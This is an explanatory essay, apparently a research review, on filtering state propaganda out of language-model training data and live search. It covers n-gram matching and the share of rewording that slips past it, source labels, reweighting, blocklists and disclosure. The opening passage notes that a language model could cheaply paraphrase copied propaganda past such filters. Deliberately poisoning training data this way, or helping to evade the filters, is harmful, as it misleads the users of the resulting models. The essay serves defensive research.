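Replacing 10% of the words leaves 59% of the runs intact, and replacing 20% leaves 33%. An editor could get a copied paragraph past Tilde's rule by changing about 13% of its words. Under the threshold that Waight and colleagues used, a full-length copy would still match until about 28% of its words had changed. Human editors seldom rewrite that much, but a language model can do it almost for free. The method cannot detect translated copies, and the Pravda network translates most of what it publishes.

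Waight and colleagues suspect that official text influences models most when it states its main ideas in the same words each time. The repeated wording also makes the text easy for a filter to match. A government that varied its wording to escape the filter might lose some of that influence.

Deleting every matching document would remove less than 2% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, but nearly a quarter of those that mention Central Committee plenums, including any that quote official language to criticize it. It also wouldn't restore the criticism that censors have removed.

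### Labeling the source

A developer could keep state media in the training data and tell the model where each text came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a way to do this with little extra computation, by putting each page's web address before its text during pretraining. The model can then learn how sources differ. The last stage of training omits the addresses so that the model also works without them. After training, a user can steer the model by starting a prompt with a suitable address, real or invented.

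Including web addresses makes training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with them on 60 billion tokens did as well across nine tasks as an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels giving a page's educational score, topic or format did not noticeably speed up training.

This research measured general performance and didn't look at propaganda. The failure of the quality scores is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes to label pages with a reliability rating, though a rating of the publisher contains different information from a score of the text. The results with addresses are also less promising than they seem, because when *Metadata Conditioning* replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, the codes had much the same effect. This suggests that a label helps mainly by grouping a site's pages. A model could learn from such a label that RT's articles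 resemble one another without learning that the Russian government pays for them.

Labels also have the same weakness as blocklists, because a government script copied onto a company's website would get the company's address.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports another drawback. The researchers trained models on artificial languages with simple rules, so they knew exactly what there was to learn. Models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text they were reading when they had only a short passage. Chatbot users often write short questions, and hardly any of these begin with a web address.

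Researchers could test labels directly by adapting the experiment that Waight and colleagues ran on Llama 2. They could train two versions of the model on the same scripted news, adding a line that names the publisher at the start of each article for only one version, then ask both about China's government. If labels help, the answers from the version trained with publisher names should shift less than the other's when the question has no label.

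### Giving scarce sources more weight

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest using data on who blocks crawlers to adjust how often each kind of source appears in training. They don't test the idea, but survey researchers use a similar correction when some groups of people rarely answer. If a fraction *b* of a group's text is missing because of blocking, each remaining page from that group counts

1 / (1 − *b*)

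times. Outlets with high factual ratings ban GPTBot at a rate of 55.4%, so for a corpus that relied on GPTBot their remaining pages would count about 2.2 times. Pages from the least factual outlets, which ban it at a rate of 3.7%, would count 1.04 times. If blocking removed text at the same rates, this would restore each group's original share.

The simplest way to count a page twice is to train on it twice, but repetition increases the risk of memorization. Tilde's team repeated text in small languages at most 2.5 times because, according to research they cite, that risk becomes greater at three or four repetitions. A weight of 2.2 is within their limit. But three-quarters of the most visited British and American news sites ban CCBot, so the weight for this group in a corpus built from Common Crawl would be 4, which exceeds the limit.

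Reweighting highly factual outlets so that their pages count about 1.8 times would restore their share of FineWeb's tokens from 0.26% to 0.46% and add only 0.2% to the total token count.

The correction works only if the outlets still in the corpus resemble the ones that left. A free public broadcaster may cover a national election much as a subscription newspaper would, but it probably won't have the newspaper's investigation of a local water contract. Weighting can't restore a fact that appeared only in the missing text, so a developer needs to license that text.

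### Should a model read propaganda?

A model that was never trained on a false claim may handle it badly when a user brings it up. Kamińska and Klynina (2026) found some evidence for this in *Friend or Foe?*, which compared Google's Gemma 3 with three versions of it that different groups had tuned: Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian, and Saiga for Russian.

Kamińska and Klynina had each model divide 100% between two rival accounts of each of ten subjects, including Crimea and the killings in Bucha. International scholarship supported one account, and the other was the Kremlin's. The researchers asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, with a detailed analytical prompt and a short conversational one. These are the results for the detailed prompt in Russian.

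| Model | Average probability for the well-supported account |
|---|---|
| Saiga (tuned for Russian) | 78% |
| MamayLM (tuned for Ukrainian) | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 (original) | 70% |
| Lapa (tuned for Ukrainian) | 50.5% |

Saiga, the Russian model, resisted the Kremlin's claims most, and Lapa, one of the two Ukrainian models, resisted them least. The gap was widest on the claim that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", where Saiga gave 95% to the well-supported account and Lapa gave 30%. Both models listed much the same facts, but Saiga described the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa treated them as a legitimate position in a historical debate.

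Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's training text contained more Russian-language journalism and scholarship that rebuts these claims. They didn't examine the training data, so this is a guess. The percentages are also erratic. In one detailed answer in Russian, Gemma wrote that the evidence for Ukrainians as a distinct nation was significantly stronger, then assigned that view only 35%. With the short prompt, it assigned the same view 75%.

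If their explanation is right, a topic filter like Tilde's could backfire, because it removes Russian-language rebuttals along with the propaganda. Adding rebuttals might then work better than deleting falsehoods. Research by Morgan Wack and others on fact-checks in training data also suggests this, but nobody has compared the two approaches in the same model.

Knowledge of propaganda has other uses. A historian may want a summary of what Russian television said about Bucha, and a fact-checker may want to know where a phrase comes from. Tonneau and colleagues think that the language models in their test did better than the small classifiers partly because of what they had learned in pretraining. A model trained on no propaganda would probably be worse at finding it.

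### Filtering live search

Filters on live search are much easier to change, because a developer can block a new site the day someone exposes it, or restore a site blocked by mistake, without retraining the model.

A search system still has each page's address, so it can show the user that a claim comes from Xinhua, or pass that information to the model. Labeling may be better than blocking when the user wants to know the Chinese government's position.

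*SWARM* took its pages from search engines, so its blocklist results apply most directly to systems that search the web to answer questions. A blocklist that catches 35% of the supporting pages offers little protection. But a system that fetches only a few pages for each question can have a capable language model read them all. Wrongly flagging a page also does less harm, because the page is lost from one answer rather than from the model's training data.

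Blocking sites from search works least well in a data void, where few reliable sources cover a topic. If the only pages about an invented scandal are on the Pravda network's sites, blocking them leaves the chatbot with no sources. It should then tell the user that it found nothing reliable, but it may instead answer from what it learned in training, which a search filter doesn't affect.

A developer could also let the chatbot search only approved sites. This blocks new propaganda sites automatically, but it blocks new newspapers too, and in small languages there may be few sites to approve.

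### Who draws up the list?

Tilde bans sanctioned sites from its training data, and *TildeOpen LLM* presents the bans as a legal obligation and "not a research decision or an editorial choice". The EU has prohibited the broadcast and distribution of several Russian state-controlled outlets since March 2022, and its General Court upheld the measure that July. A sanctions list has the advantage that officials must justify it in public and the outlets can challenge it in court.

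The law may not require a developer to remove the outlets from training data, since training a model on an article is arguably neither broadcasting nor distributing it. The measures are also a poor guide to propaganda in general, because they are part of a response to one war. They don't cover Xinhua, for example. If developers use the law to decide what to filter, a developer in Moscow can cite Russian law to remove the exiled Russian press from its training data.

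Private rating bodies cover more countries and judge outlets on their record, but American conservatives accuse NewsGuard of bias, and Media Bias/Fact Check concentrates on English-language sources. Readers can ignore a rating they disagree with, but a developer who uses either body's ratings as a blocklist removes outlets from the training data without the chatbot's users knowing.

Filtering out every outlet on a list of "state media" would also remove public broadcasters. FineWeb contains 6.7 million English pages from Australian state media, 6.4 million from British and 5 million from Canadian, and Li and colleagues class all of these outlets as independent. A developer could keep them by removing only state-controlled outlets. But the 2025 labels class Voice of America as state-controlled, so this would still remove its reports from years when its newsroom was independent.

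The choice matters most in languages with little text. The table shows how much of FineWeb-2 a developer would lose in seven of them.

| Language | Pages of all kinds | Loss if all state media go | Loss if only controlled outlets go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Maltese | 489,000 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Zulu | 127,000 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
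| Tibetan | 161,000 | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Welsh | 832,000 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Catalan | 17.1 million | 3.1% | 2.6% |

Exempting independent outlets from the filter would fully protect text in Māori, Scottish Gaelic and Welsh, but would make almost no difference for Maltese, Zulu or Tibetan. In Tibetan, as in Uyghur, the controlled group may include both Chinese state outlets and Radio Free Asia, so deleting that group could remove both Chinese state propaganda and one of the main sources that counter it.

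### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't tell which of these methods OpenAI or Anthropic uses, because neither company publishes its training data. According to DFRLab, Meta deduplicates, filters and scores its data before training, but that description is too general to show whether Meta excludes any news source on political grounds. Meta's filters let through the RT article and the Chinese broadcaster's press release that DFRLab got Llama to reproduce.

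Tilde's team believes it was the first to filter training data for Russian state propaganda in this way, though other companies may have done the same without announcing it. The EU's AI Act requires some openness about training data, and Tilde cites it as a reason for describing its sources and filters in detail. Tilde also cites a measure on excluded websites in the accompanying code of practice, but that measure concerns copyright infringement, not propaganda, so a company could comply with it without disclosing how it treats state media.

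DFRLab recommends auditing Common Crawl so that developers can remove harmful material before they train on it. This would mainly help smaller companies and makers of open models, which depend more on public archives and are less likely to have rigorous filters. Outsiders could check a public list of propaganda sites for mistakes, but propagandists could also read it and move their articles to unlisted sites.
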